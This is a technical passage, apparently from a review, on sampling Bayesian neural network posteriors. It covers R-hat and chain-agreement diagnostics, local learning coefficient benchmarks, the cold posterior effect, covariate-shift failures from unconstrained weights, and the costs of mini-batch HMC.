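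R-hat also cannot detect a region that no chain has visited. In the earlier example of two modes with 90% and 10% of the posterior, three chains that all stay in the smaller mode agree with each other, so R-hat is about 1, but their average prediction is 0.1 instead of 0.82. Starting the chains from different random weights makes this failure less likely but does not rule it out, since every start may lead to the same kind of region.

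Checking R-hat one weight at a time can also miss differences in how the weights are correlated. For example, a posterior over two weights could have two separate ridges, one where $w_1 \approx w_2$ and one where $w_1 \approx -w_2$, with each weight following a standard Gaussian on both ridges. A chain on the first ridge and a chain on the second would never overlap, yet R-hat would be near 1 for both weights. R-hat for the product $w_1 w_2$ would reveal the problem.

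### R-hat in the largest experiment

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for the networks' predicted probabilities on test data and for the raw weights. About 91% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB had an R-hat below 1.1. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and ten classes, so roughly 9,000 of its 100,000 probabilities did not meet that threshold. Most weights showed no sign of poor mixing, but some had very large R-hats, so the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space.

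Izmailov and colleagues considered the function-space values more important. They did not expect the chains to explore the whole posterior, and thought a chain was extremely unlikely to jump between isolated modes.

In a thread about these results on the forum for the statistics program Stan, *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, one user objected that 1.1 is a loose threshold, since Stan's documentation for R recommends 1.05 and a 2022 paper recommends 1.01. The usual definition takes the square root of the ratio and Izmailov and colleagues do not, so their 1.1 corresponds to about 1.05 on the usual scale, which is still much looser than 1.01. The same user noted that, with so many quantities and such short chains, some values would be large even after convergence, but thought the overall distribution still suggested that the chains had not converged.

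Matthew Hoffman, who co-authored both the experiment and the No-U-Turn Sampler, replied in the thread that if swapped hidden units were the only obstacle, R-hat would be poor for the weights but fine for the predictions. R-hat for the predictions was not entirely fine, so Hoffman concluded that this explanation was not quite right. Hoffman was still surprised by how close the variation between chains came to the variation within them, and was unsure whether anyone had ever drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite network.

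The low values for most weights are weak evidence of mixing. Another user pointed out that weights that have no effect on the network's output follow the prior, so they look the same in every chain. Hoffman pictured the posterior of a large network as a shell of finely veined marble. The shell is the typical set of the prior, and the veins are the weight settings that fit almost every training example. If the veins are fine and evenly spread, each weight on its own has nearly the same mean and variance as under the prior, even in a chain that never leaves one vein. As far as Hoffman could tell, this was roughly true of the middle layers, while weights near the input and output had heavier tails. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) also lists conformity to the prior among the main effects of surplus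 weights.

Hoffman called R-hat "just a screen" and described an easy way to make it misleadingly good by randomly reordering the hidden units after every sample. This is a valid sampling step, and it would give all the interchangeable weights in a layer the same distribution in every chain. R-hat for the weights would then improve without the chains reaching any new functions.

Good R-hat values for the weights would therefore not have proved much, and bad ones can be harmless. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) nevertheless warns against ignoring weight space, because the structure of that space helps explain where samplers get stuck. R-hat for the predictions is more relevant, but it measures convergence only on the inputs used to compute it. Izmailov and colleagues computed it on test data from the same source as the training data, where the posterior constrains predictions most.

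### The chains disagree on corrupted images

Sharma and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 samples that Izmailov and colleagues had released to compare the chains on less familiar inputs. For each chain, they averaged the predicted probabilities over its samples and took the most probable class. They counted the images on which all three chains chose the same class. This measure is stricter than the original agreement measure, which compared one chain with the average of the other two.

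All three chains agreed on 90% of the ordinary test images. On some types of corrupted image, agreement fell below 60%.

Some disagreement is inevitable with a finite number of samples. To estimate how much, Sharma and colleagues bootstrapped the first chain, drawing samples from it with replacement to create artificial chains. These agreed on more than 94% of the images in every data set. The real chains differed far more than this sampling variation could explain. Their accuracy also differed by up to 8 percentage points on certain corruptions, and the second chain was less robust than the other two on all of them. Sharma and colleagues conclude that no single chain explored the full range of predictions under the posterior, and that further chains would probably find more.

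The bootstrap treats the samples as independent, so it somewhat understates how much the chains should be expected to disagree. If correlation between neighbouring samples reduced the effective sample size from 240 to 24, the averages of chains that sample the posterior correctly would spread about three times as widely as the bootstrap estimates. The test therefore can't distinguish chains that are permanently stuck from chains that are moving too slowly. In either case, a chain of this length does not give a reliable posterior average on corrupted images.

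This also weakens the experiment's evidence about unfamiliar inputs. If robustness depends on which chain is run, HMC's poor results on corrupted images are partly due to these three chains and not only to the posterior. The evidence for the HMC average is considerably better on ordinary test images, though 10% disagreement on the predicted class is not negligible when the chains' combined error rate is also about 10%.

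### Whether the chains weight modes correctly

The researcher Lucius Bushnaq makes a more basic objection in a forum post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. Bushnaq believes that the HMC networks generalised worse than ordinarily trained ones, which would be surprising because Bayesian updating should make the best possible use of the data. Bushnaq also argues that networks generalise because far more weight settings produce simple functions than complex ones, so a correct sampler would spend most of its time in the large regions that correspond to simple functions. Bushnaq guesses that the chains instead move quickly between modes and spend too much time in small ones, where solutions generalise poorly. Good R-hat values in function space would not rule this out, since the posterior is a distribution over weights.

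The premise is mostly wrong. These are the accuracies that Izmailov and colleagues report:

| Test images | HMC | One network, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.64% | 83.44% |
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 70.91% | 71.04% |

HMC was clearly better on familiar data, and its loss on corrupted data was too small to need an explanation. Even a large loss on corrupted data would not show that the sampler had failed, because Bayesian updating is optimal on average when the model and prior are right and the test data come from the same process as the training data. Corrupted test data don't meet the last condition. One commenter on the post agrees with Bushnaq and another asks for further reading, but neither questions the post's premise.

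The proposed mechanism does not fit HMC either. The acceptance step makes as much probability flow from one region to another as flows back. If mode A has 90% of the posterior and mode B has 10%, then

$$0.9 \times P(A \to B) = 0.1 \times P(B \to A),$$

so the chain leaves B nine times as readily as A. A chain that hops often between the two would spend about 90% of its time in A, as it should. Wrong weights come from hopping too rarely, because the starting point then decides which mode a chain samples.

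Bushnaq is right, however, that good R-hat values in function space do not prove correct sampling. Chains can agree because they all entered the same kind of region during burn-in, even if that region holds little of the posterior probability. A chain need not visit weight settings that only reorder the hidden units, but it must sample each function in proportion to the total posterior probability of the weights that produce it. Neither R-hat nor the bootstrap test measures that probability.

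A direct test would estimate how much of the posterior each visited region holds and compare it with the time the chains spent there. A method described in a LessWrong post on estimating the probability of sampling a trained neural network might help. Starting from a trained network, it explores random directions in weight space to estimate how likely a random draw from the prior is to behave the same way. Multiplying that probability by the likelihood of the training data would give the region's relative weight in the posterior.

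### Measuring volume around a known solution

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested samplers on an artificial kind of network, with up to about 100 million weights, for which the correct local volume is known from theory. They chose this approach because the usual convergence theorems for mini-batch samplers assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and networks with several layers violate that assumption.

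Their measure is the local learning coefficient, written $\lambda$. Take a minimum $w_0$ of the expected loss $L$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ a whole number called the multiplicity. A small $\lambda$ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so the minimum is broad. Three losses for two weights, each weight between −1 and 1, show how it works:

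| Loss | Volume within $\epsilon$ of the minimum | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | $\pi\epsilon$ | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | $4\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | $4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\epsilon)$ | 1/2 |

The first loss is an ordinary bowl, for which $\lambda$ is always half the number of weights. In the second, $w_2$ has no effect, so $\lambda$ drops from 1 to 1/2. In the third, two flat valleys cross at the origin, which adds a logarithmic factor to the volume and makes $m = 2$. Reducing $\epsilon$ by a factor of 100 shrinks the volume a hundredfold for the bowl but only tenfold for the second loss.

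A sampler can estimate $\lambda$ from how far the loss rises above its value at $w_0$:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w_0)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L_n$ is the average training loss, and $\beta = 1/\log n$ is a factor that flattens the posterior. The expectation averages over samples near $w_0$. Each bowl-shaped direction adds 1/2 to the estimate, and flat directions add nothing. A sampler whose steps take it to points where the loss is too high overestimates $\lambda$.

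The test networks are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another with no activation function in between. They can compute only linear functions, but their loss has a complicated set of flat directions because many combinations of matrices have the same product. Recent mathematical results give the exact $\lambda$ at the minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers, starting each chain at a known minimum and adding a Gaussian prior centred there to keep it nearby. Each chain took 50,000 steps with batches of 500 examples from a data set of a million, or 25 epochs.

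Two of the five are SGLD and SGHMC, and the other three also work without an acceptance step. SGNHT is a variant of SGHMC that adjusts its friction automatically. RMSPropSGLD divides each weight's step size by the recent size of its gradient, and AdamSGLD also averages recent gradients. The ranking depended on the size of the network:

| Number of weights | Minima tested | Best samplers |
|---|---|---|
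| Up to about 10,000 | Most degenerate and generic | SGHMC and SGNHT |
| About 100,000 | Most degenerate | RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, less clearly |
| About 1 million to 100 million | Most degenerate | RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD |

The most degenerate minima have the smallest $\lambda$. On the larger networks, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. But many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate on average, while RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD because it fails conspicuously when the step size is too large, whereas AdamSGLD gets worse gradually.

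On the small networks, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD consistently overestimated $\lambda$ at generic minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. They could not repeat the test on large networks because computing the exact $\lambda$ at a generic minimum is infeasible there. The two samplers that did best in the benchmark may therefore have a bias at large scale that it could not detect.

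The last experiment used a small language model, a four-layer attention-only transformer. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated $\lambda$ at several stages of training for individual attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between words. RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves at different step sizes and its loss had fewer spikes, whereas SGLD was erratic. No exact answer exists for this model, so the test measured stability rather than accuracy, and a biased sampler can still be stable.

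### What local accuracy leaves unknown

The local learning coefficient depends only on the loss, so an accurate estimate doesn't show that a sampler explored the flat directions. With the loss $w_1^2$, a chain that never moves $w_2$ still gives the correct value of 1/2. Since some flat directions provide the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, a sampler could do very well on the benchmark and still produce overconfident predictions on those inputs.

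Each chain also starts at a known minimum, and the extra prior stops it from leaving, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a sampler finds other modes or weights them correctly. In principle $\lambda$ could help with the weighting, because most of the posterior lies within about $1/n$ of the minimum loss, where the volume is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$. If two modes have equal loss, the one whose $\lambda$ is smaller by 1 would have about $n$ times the probability. But if $\lambda$ is 1,000, a 1% error in estimating it changes the estimated weight of a mode by a factor of $n^{10}$, or about $10^{46}$ with the 40,960 images of the CIFAR-10 run.

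Inference methods can also be tested without an exact answer, because Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in two parts, provided that the posterior from the first part serves as the prior for the second. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) checked properties of this kind on synthetic regression and image classification. Several common methods failed, including variational inference, the Laplace approximation and SGLD. Their updates were inconsistent, and they lost information from old data when new data arrived. SGLD can therefore misrepresent how the posterior as a whole responds to data even when it measures the volume around one solution fairly well, as it did at generic minima of the small linear networks.

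## Controlled tests of whether an accurately sampled posterior is calibrated

Good samples give calibrated predictions only if the prior and likelihood are close enough to the truth. Researchers test this by keeping the sampler fixed while they change the model, the training labels or the test images. What they have varied most is the posterior's temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}.$$

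At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. Below 1 it is a cold posterior, which concentrates on the weights with the highest density. With a Gaussian prior, cooling to $T = 0.1$ has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and cutting the prior's variance to a tenth. (Temperature scaling is different, because it rescales the outputs of a finished network.)

If the data come from the model, no temperature gives a better expected log predictive density than $T = 1$. So if a colder posterior predicts held-out data better by more than chance would explain, either the sampler is inaccurate or the model is wrong.

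### The cold posterior effect

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues tried a range of temperatures. They sampled ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the CNN-LSTM on film reviews, using mini-batch gradients and no acceptance step. In each cycle, they lowered the step size from a high value to zero and kept the final network. For CIFAR-10, 50-epoch cycles gave 27 networks.

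At $T = 1$, the average of these networks classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for one ordinarily trained network. Lowering the temperature below 0.1 improved accuracy and log predictive density, and even at $T = 0.0001$ the average beat the single network. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also improved the ECE and the Brier score on both tasks.

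An inaccurate sampler could produce the same pattern, so Wenzel and colleagues checked theirs with two quantities. With $d$ weights and momentum variances $\mu_i$, they are

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \frac{m_i^2}{\mu_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{d}\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial w_i}.$$

Both should equal $T$ on average. For the second, take the example of a single Gaussian weight with $U = w^2/2\sigma^2$. At temperature $T$ the weight has variance $T\sigma^2$, so $w\,dU/dw = w^2/\sigma^2$ has mean $T$.

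For CIFAR-10 at $T = 1$, Wenzel and colleagues computed the first quantity separately for each group of weights, and 98.9% of the values were inside the range that should contain 99% of them. The second quantity averaged 0.94. A cruder version of the sampler had only 67.6% of the values inside the range and an average of 1.7 for the second quantity, yet its accuracy was still 86.9%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to sampling quality. However, both quantities would look right even for a chain confined to one mode, so they can't show that a sampler has covered the posterior.

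Wenzel and colleagues compared their sampler with HMC on networks small enough for HMC to be practical, with ten hidden units per layer. They generated the labels from a network whose weights were drawn at random from the prior, so the model was correctly specified. The two samplers agreed closely, and both did best at $T = 1$. Both used full-batch gradients, so the comparison tested whether the lack of an acceptance step in Wenzel and colleagues' sampler mattered, but did not test mini-batch noise. Izmailov and colleagues ran a similar check on a regression problem, and the true function stayed within three standard deviations of the mean prediction in both of their HMC chains.

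Wenzel and colleagues also found that neither mini-batch noise nor the limited number of samples could explain the effect on the real data sets. Temperatures below 1 were best at every batch size they tried, and extrapolating to infinitely many samples did not make $T = 1$ competitive. The remaining possible explanations were the likelihood and the prior. Their prior was a standard Gaussian for every weight, and a network drawn from it typically assigned almost all the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. This is an implausible prior, but changing its variance did not remove the effect.

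### The role of data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues repeated the film-review test with full-batch HMC. They ran one chain at each of six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 and kept 40 samples from each. Accuracy and log-likelihood were best at $T = 1$, where HMC also beat a deep ensemble. Colder posteriors had a slightly better ECE. The result at $T = 1$ is the most direct evidence that the ordinary posterior can predict well on real data, although it rests on only 40 samples from one chain. Colder posteriors also take more computation to sample, because HMC needs smaller steps. The chain at $T = 0.03$ used steps 33 times smaller than the one at $T = 1$.

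On CIFAR-10, they tested temperature by rerunning the mini-batch code from Wenzel and colleagues rather than using HMC. They ran it with and without data augmentation, and with either batch normalization or filter response normalization.

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T = 1$ | Accuracy, $T = 0.1$ | Log predictive density, $T = 1$ | Log predictive density, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
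| Batch | Yes | 87.46% | 91.12% | −0.376 | −0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47% | 89.63% | −0.434 | −0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.93% | 85.20% | −0.401 | −0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.27% | 80.84% | −0.471 | −0.574 |

Cooling improved results with augmentation and worsened them without it, whichever normalization the network used. Wenzel and colleagues had already tried a network with neither augmentation nor batch normalization. Their best accuracy was 87.8% at $T = 0.02$, compared with 87.1% at $T = 1$, and the log predictive density was about the same. Engineers may still prefer a cold posterior because the best result with augmentation in the table is four percentage points above the best result without it.

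Augmentation matters because it changes the likelihood. If training picks at random among $K$ altered versions $x_1, \dots, x_K$ of an image, the log-likelihood averages over them, and the image contributes

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x_k, w)^{1/K}.$$

Each version then counts as only $1/K$ of an observation. Suppose $K = 10$ and a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 on one version. This multiplies the likelihood by $0.01^{0.1} = 0.63$ instead of 0.01, so the posterior keeps networks that fit the altered images badly. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) conclude in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that this softening causes underconfidence, which a cold posterior corrects. Averaging the network's probabilities over the versions, instead of their logarithms, gives a proper likelihood, but Kapoor and colleagues report that Nabarro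 and colleagues tried this and still found the cold posterior effect.

### Labels that are cleaner than the model assumes

The standard likelihood may overstate the noise in the labels even without augmentation. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) argues that this happens on benchmarks such as CIFAR, where the labels are so reliable that labelling an image again would add little information. In regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian process prior, cooling is exactly equivalent to multiplying the noise variance and the prior variance by $T$, so a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model that assumes less noise. This exact equivalence does not hold for classifiers.

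Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the problem for a classifier with $C$ classes. If all possible sets of class probabilities are equally likely beforehand, one observed label raises the expected probability of that class from $1/C$ to $2/(C+1)$. With 100 classes, the model would be only 2% confident in the correct label of its own training image. Raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ changes the expected probability to

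$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T},$$

which is about 50% for $T = 0.01$. The calculation exaggerates the problem for real networks, whose priors do not make all class probabilities equally likely. HMC's samples on CIFAR-10 were often very confident even on test images. But it shows that an ordinary classifier has no setting for label noise, whereas a regression model has a noise variance. Kapoor and colleagues therefore use a likelihood with such a setting, and it matched or beat cold posteriors at $T = 1$, even with augmentation.

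The way people build data sets could explain why the labels are so clean. In the model that Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, proposes, $S$ people label each image and the data set includes it only if they all agree. If each person picks label $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, w)$, all of them pick it with probability

$$p(y \mid x, w)^S.$$

This is the usual likelihood sharpened to a temperature of $1/S$, with the prior unchanged. With three labellers and two classes, an image with class probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 enters the data set 73% of the time, and one with equal probabilities 25% of the time. The data set therefore contains few ambiguous images, and a model that ignores the selection will overestimate their number.

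Aitchison tested the idea on photographs of galaxies, each classified by about 50 volunteers. One data set contained randomly chosen galaxies and the other those on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling reduced the test error by about two-thirds on the high-agreement set but by only about 20% on the random one. Aitchison augmented both sets with random rotations, so augmentation alone cannot explain the difference.

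In another test, Aitchison trained a network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with about 50 human labels each. Cooling helped far less than it did with one label per image. Aitchison acknowledges that this is unsurprising, since 50 labels make the likelihood 50 times stronger, much as cooling does, but argues that a Bayesian model should use all the labels people gave. When random errors were added to ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the benefit of cooling disappeared and eventually reversed, which also fits the view that cold posteriors compensate for overstated label noise.

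### More than one cause

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested these explanations separately, using the mini-batch sampler from Wenzel and colleagues. They found no cold posterior effect on the full CIFAR-10 and SVHN data sets without augmentation, although people had curated both. They then used trained networks to simulate the labellers and filtered images by whether these simulated labellers agreed. Filtering only the training images did not produce the effect, but filtering the test images as well did. A confident model benefits from filtered test images because the filter removes ambiguous ones, on which high confidence would be penalised.

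Their most informative experiment used random subsets of SVHN, again without augmentation. The effect returned and was stronger with 4,096 images than with 32,768. Random selection doesn't change label quality, but a smaller subset gives the prior more relative weight, because the log-likelihood is a sum over the training examples while the log prior enters only once. Noci and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the prior is at fault, and they conclude that cold posteriors have several causes and no simple fix.

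Work from the last two years supports the same conclusion. *Priors Matter* (2025) studies Bayesian Q-learning, in which an agent learns from experience how much reward each action will bring. Agents with colder posteriors performed better on a set of small video games, averaged over 50 runs per temperature. Reinforcement learning has no human labellers, so the selection of easy images can't explain this result.

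In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared approximate methods that take much less compute than HMC. They trained image classifiers without augmentation, under four families of prior and at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. The results varied little with the prior family but greatly with the method. Mean-field variational inference showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, while the Laplace approximation behaved inconsistently. They cite earlier work by Odgers and others showing that this kind of variational inference can overestimate the spread of predictions, which cooling offsets. A cold posterior effect in an approximate method is therefore weak evidence that the exact posterior is miscalibrated.

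### Calibration on familiar data

HMC was underconfident on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, where deep ensembles and variational inference were closer to calibrated. An overstated noise level is one possible explanation. But many of HMC's individual networks were overconfident, which suggests that much of the underconfidence in their averaged predictions came from disagreement between the networks.

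Overconfident networks can have a calibrated average. Suppose that for one kind of blurry image, 70% of the sampled networks give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the other 30% give it 0.01, with the remaining probability on "dog". The average probability of "cat" is about 0.70. If 70% of such images show cats, the average is calibrated, but a network picked at random is right only $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of the time, despite being 99% confident. If 85% of the images showed cats, the average would be underconfident, as HMC's was.

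Izmailov and colleagues use this to explain why the width of the prior hardly mattered in their tests. A wide prior makes large weights more likely, and these push the output probabilities towards 0 or 1. Once the probabilities are near those limits, widening the prior further changes little. Very narrow priors hurt performance, but HMC beat an ordinarily trained network at every width they tried.

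They also compared three shapes of prior on the film reviews, using 80 HMC samples for each:

| Prior on each weight | Accuracy | ECE | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6% | 0.029 | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 86.3% | 0.025 | −0.317 |
| Logistic | 86.9% | 0.024 | −0.304 |

The logistic prior, which gives large weights more probability than a Gaussian does, did best on all three measures. But the differences are too small to establish a ranking with only one chain per prior. All three priors also treat the weights as independent and centre them on zero, so the test covers only a narrow range of possible priors.

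### Corrupted images

HMC did much worse when the test images differed from the training images. Izmailov and colleagues applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the CIFAR-10 test set at five intensities. The table gives the average accuracy and its standard deviation over three runs.

| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| SGLD | 78.80% ± 0.17 |
| SGHMC | 78.20% ± 0.25 |
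| Deep ensemble of 50 | 76.99% ± 0.39 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 75.40% ± 0.34 |
| One network | 71.04% ± 1.80 |
| HMC | 70.91% ± 0.93 |

HMC made 37% more errors than SGLD, although the two were almost equally accurate on clean images. No method consistently had the best ECE, possibly because an underconfident model can lose some accuracy before it becomes overconfident. Even so, a system that deferred to a person whenever it was unsure would have to defer more often with HMC, because more of HMC's predictions would be wrong.

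The same pattern appeared with a small network on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, when Izmailov and colleagues added heavy noise to the test images. The ordinarily trained network classified almost 60% of the noisy images correctly, while individual HMC samples classified only about 20% correctly. HMC at $T = 0.001$ was about as robust as ordinary training. All the methods did about equally well on clean digits, so testing only on those would not have revealed the problem.

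### Weights that the data never constrain

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* explains much of this failure. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black (value 0). A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel multiplies only 0 during training, so it doesn't affect the likelihood. Its posterior is therefore identical to its prior, and every posterior sample gives it a new random value.

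This does no harm until the corner pixels change. Suppose there are 100 of these dead pixels, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.45, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 reaches every pixel at test time. Each hidden unit then receives an additional random input with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{100} \times 0.45 \times 0.5 = 2.25.$$

Averaging over many posterior samples does not cancel this out, because the network is nonlinear. If a ReLU unit's other inputs add up to 0, its output should be 0. But the unit passes on positive disturbances and blocks negative ones, so its average output is about $0.4 \times 2.25 = 0.9$. In a linear model, the positive and negative disturbances would cancel in the mean prediction.

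Ordinary training with weight decay avoids the problem. Only the penalty on large weights acts on a weight attached to a dead pixel, so it shrinks that weight to zero. The trained network then ignores the corners, and so does an ensemble of such networks.

Constant pixels are one case of a more general problem. If two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, the training data don't constrain the difference between their weights either. The posterior for that difference stays as wide as the prior, which disturbs the prediction when the two pixels differ in a new image. The paper proves the same for any linear relation that holds across all the training inputs, and extends the result to convolutional networks, where the relation has to hold within small patches of the images.

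Experiments on MNIST confirmed the prediction. In directions where the training images hardly vary, the first-layer weights in the HMC samples had almost exactly their prior distribution, while those of the trained network were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation hurt the performance of the HMC average but not that of the trained network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation. HMC also performed well on rotated or shifted digits and badly on noisy ones, which fits the theory.

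This failure is a property of the exact posterior, so longer chains would not fix it. It also shows a weakness in the usual argument for Bayesian averaging. The unconstrained directions do provide uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, as that argument claims, but an independent Gaussian prior treats a pixel that was black in every training image as just as relevant as one in the middle of the digit. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet-20 HMC average was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for an ordinarily trained network.

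One repair is to change the prior on the first layer. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the paper's EmpCov prior is

$$w_{\text{first}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ a\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $a$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In directions where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the weights stay close to zero. With this prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles in two of the settings tested: a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It still lost to ordinary training on images with altered contrast, and it brought little improvement for a convolutional network on MNIST, which needed a further change to the prior.

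Heavy-tailed priors did not solve the problem, because they also leave the weights independent of each other and of the inputs. Cooling helps by shrinking the spread in every direction. At $T = 0.01$, the disturbance in the example falls from 2.25 to about 0.22. In the experiments, cooling improved accuracy under several kinds of noise but reduced it for brighter or striped digits, and the average gain was small.

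### Whether the posterior is the wrong target

Wenzel and colleagues question the value of a more accurate approximation if the true posterior predicts poorly. One response is to stop targeting the true posterior and choose the temperature that predicts best on held-out data. For approximate methods, Cheng and colleagues recommend prioritizing this over extensive tuning of simple priors. The alternative is to keep the posterior as the target and revise the prior and likelihood.

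The evidence favours repairing the model rather than cooling the posterior. On artificial data generated from the model, $T = 1$ was best, whereas cooling should have helped there too if Bayesian averaging were itself the problem. Temperature is also a crude correction, since one number has to correct for the label noise, the augmentation and the prior on thousands of unconstrained directions. Still, $T = 1$ is unlikely to be exactly optimal in practice. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, any realistic model is at least slightly wrong, and tempering can partly compensate for many kinds of error.

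However, someone has to notice the dead-pixel problem before they can fix it, and the usual method of tuning a prior or temperature on held-out data would not reveal it. Held-out MNIST digits also have black corners, so a model can score well on them and still fail on noisy images.

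## Theory and experiments on replacing full gradients with mini-batches

Most samplers for large networks estimate the gradient from a small random batch of training examples, because a full-batch gradient takes a pass over the whole training set at every leapfrog step. With $N$ training examples and a batch of $B$, the estimate is

$$\nabla \tilde U(w) = -\frac{N}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) - \nabla \log p(w).$$

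The mini-batch gradient estimate equals the full gradient when averaged over random batches. A batch of 80 images from the 40,960 in the CIFAR-10 run would need 1/512 of the computation.

The estimate is very noisy, though. Suppose $w$ is the unknown mean of $N$ observations with standard deviation 1, and the prior is flat. The posterior has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N}$, so at a typical posterior draw the full gradient is about $\sqrt{N}$. The error of the mini-batch estimate has standard deviation $N/\sqrt{B}$, which is $\sqrt{N/B}$ times as large, or about 23 times for a mini-batch of 80 observations out of 40,960. Ordinary training tolerates such noise because it only has to find a low point of the loss and can shrink its steps as it goes. A sampler has to reproduce the posterior's spread, and gradient noise makes its samples more spread out.

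### How gradient noise adds energy

Let $V$ be the variance of the error in one weight's gradient. In a step of size $\varepsilon$, the error gives the weight's momentum $m$ a random kick with variance $\varepsilon^2 V$. The kick is as likely to push forwards as backwards, but it raises the average of $m^2$ by $\varepsilon^2 V$, so the kinetic energy grows on average by $\varepsilon^2 V/2$ per weight at every step.

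Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, simulated Hamiltonian dynamics with noisy gradients for one weight with a standard Gaussian posterior. With a step size of 0.1 and a noise variance of 4, the energy grows by an average of 0.02 per step. This adds up to 300 over their 15,000 steps, while the average energy under the correct distribution is 1, and their plot shows the trajectory diverging. They also proved that the noisy dynamics do not preserve the correct distribution, even if simulated exactly.

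Drawing new momenta discards some of the surplus energy. In this example, a new draw every 50 steps would stop the growth, but the chain would settle at a variance of about 2.1 instead of 1.

### Why the acceptance test needs all the data

The acceptance step could correct the error, but it depends on energy differences of about 1, and $U$ is a sum over all training examples. An estimate from 80 of the 40,960 images would be accurate to within about 1 only if the change in loss varied by less than about 0.0002 from image to image. A reliable acceptance step therefore requires a pass over the whole training set.

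Testing after every few steps gives back most of the savings. Testing rarely lets the energy error build up, and Chen and colleagues warn that acceptance rates then become very low. For $d$ weights and a trajectory of length $\tau$, the average gain is

$$D = \frac{d\,\tau\,\varepsilon V}{2}.$$

With many weights, the gain is roughly Gaussian with variance $2D$, so the acceptance probability is $2\Phi(-\sqrt{D/2})$. This is 48% for $D = 1$, 2.5% for $D = 10$ and one in 650 billion for $D = 100$.

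### Betancourt's argument against subsampling

Betancourt (2015) argued in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling* that subsampling removes the property that lets HMC work in many dimensions. Leapfrog error shrinks with the step size, so smaller steps can always keep the acceptance rate up as the number of weights grows, but they do not correct the error from leaving out data.

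One way to subsample is to use a single subset for a whole trajectory. Betancourt's example has 500 observations with standard deviation 2 and a standard Gaussian prior on their mean, which gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.089. If a trajectory uses only 10 of the observations, its potential energy has the right width, but the minimum is typically about seven posterior standard deviations from the full-data minimum. With 250 observations, the minimum is still off by about one posterior standard deviation.

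Betancourt then increased the number of unknown means. With the same amount of computation, smaller steps kept the acceptance rate constant for the full data, but the rate soon collapsed for subsets. The comparison put the subsets at a disadvantage because they came from only five of the 25 batches, so most of the data was never used.

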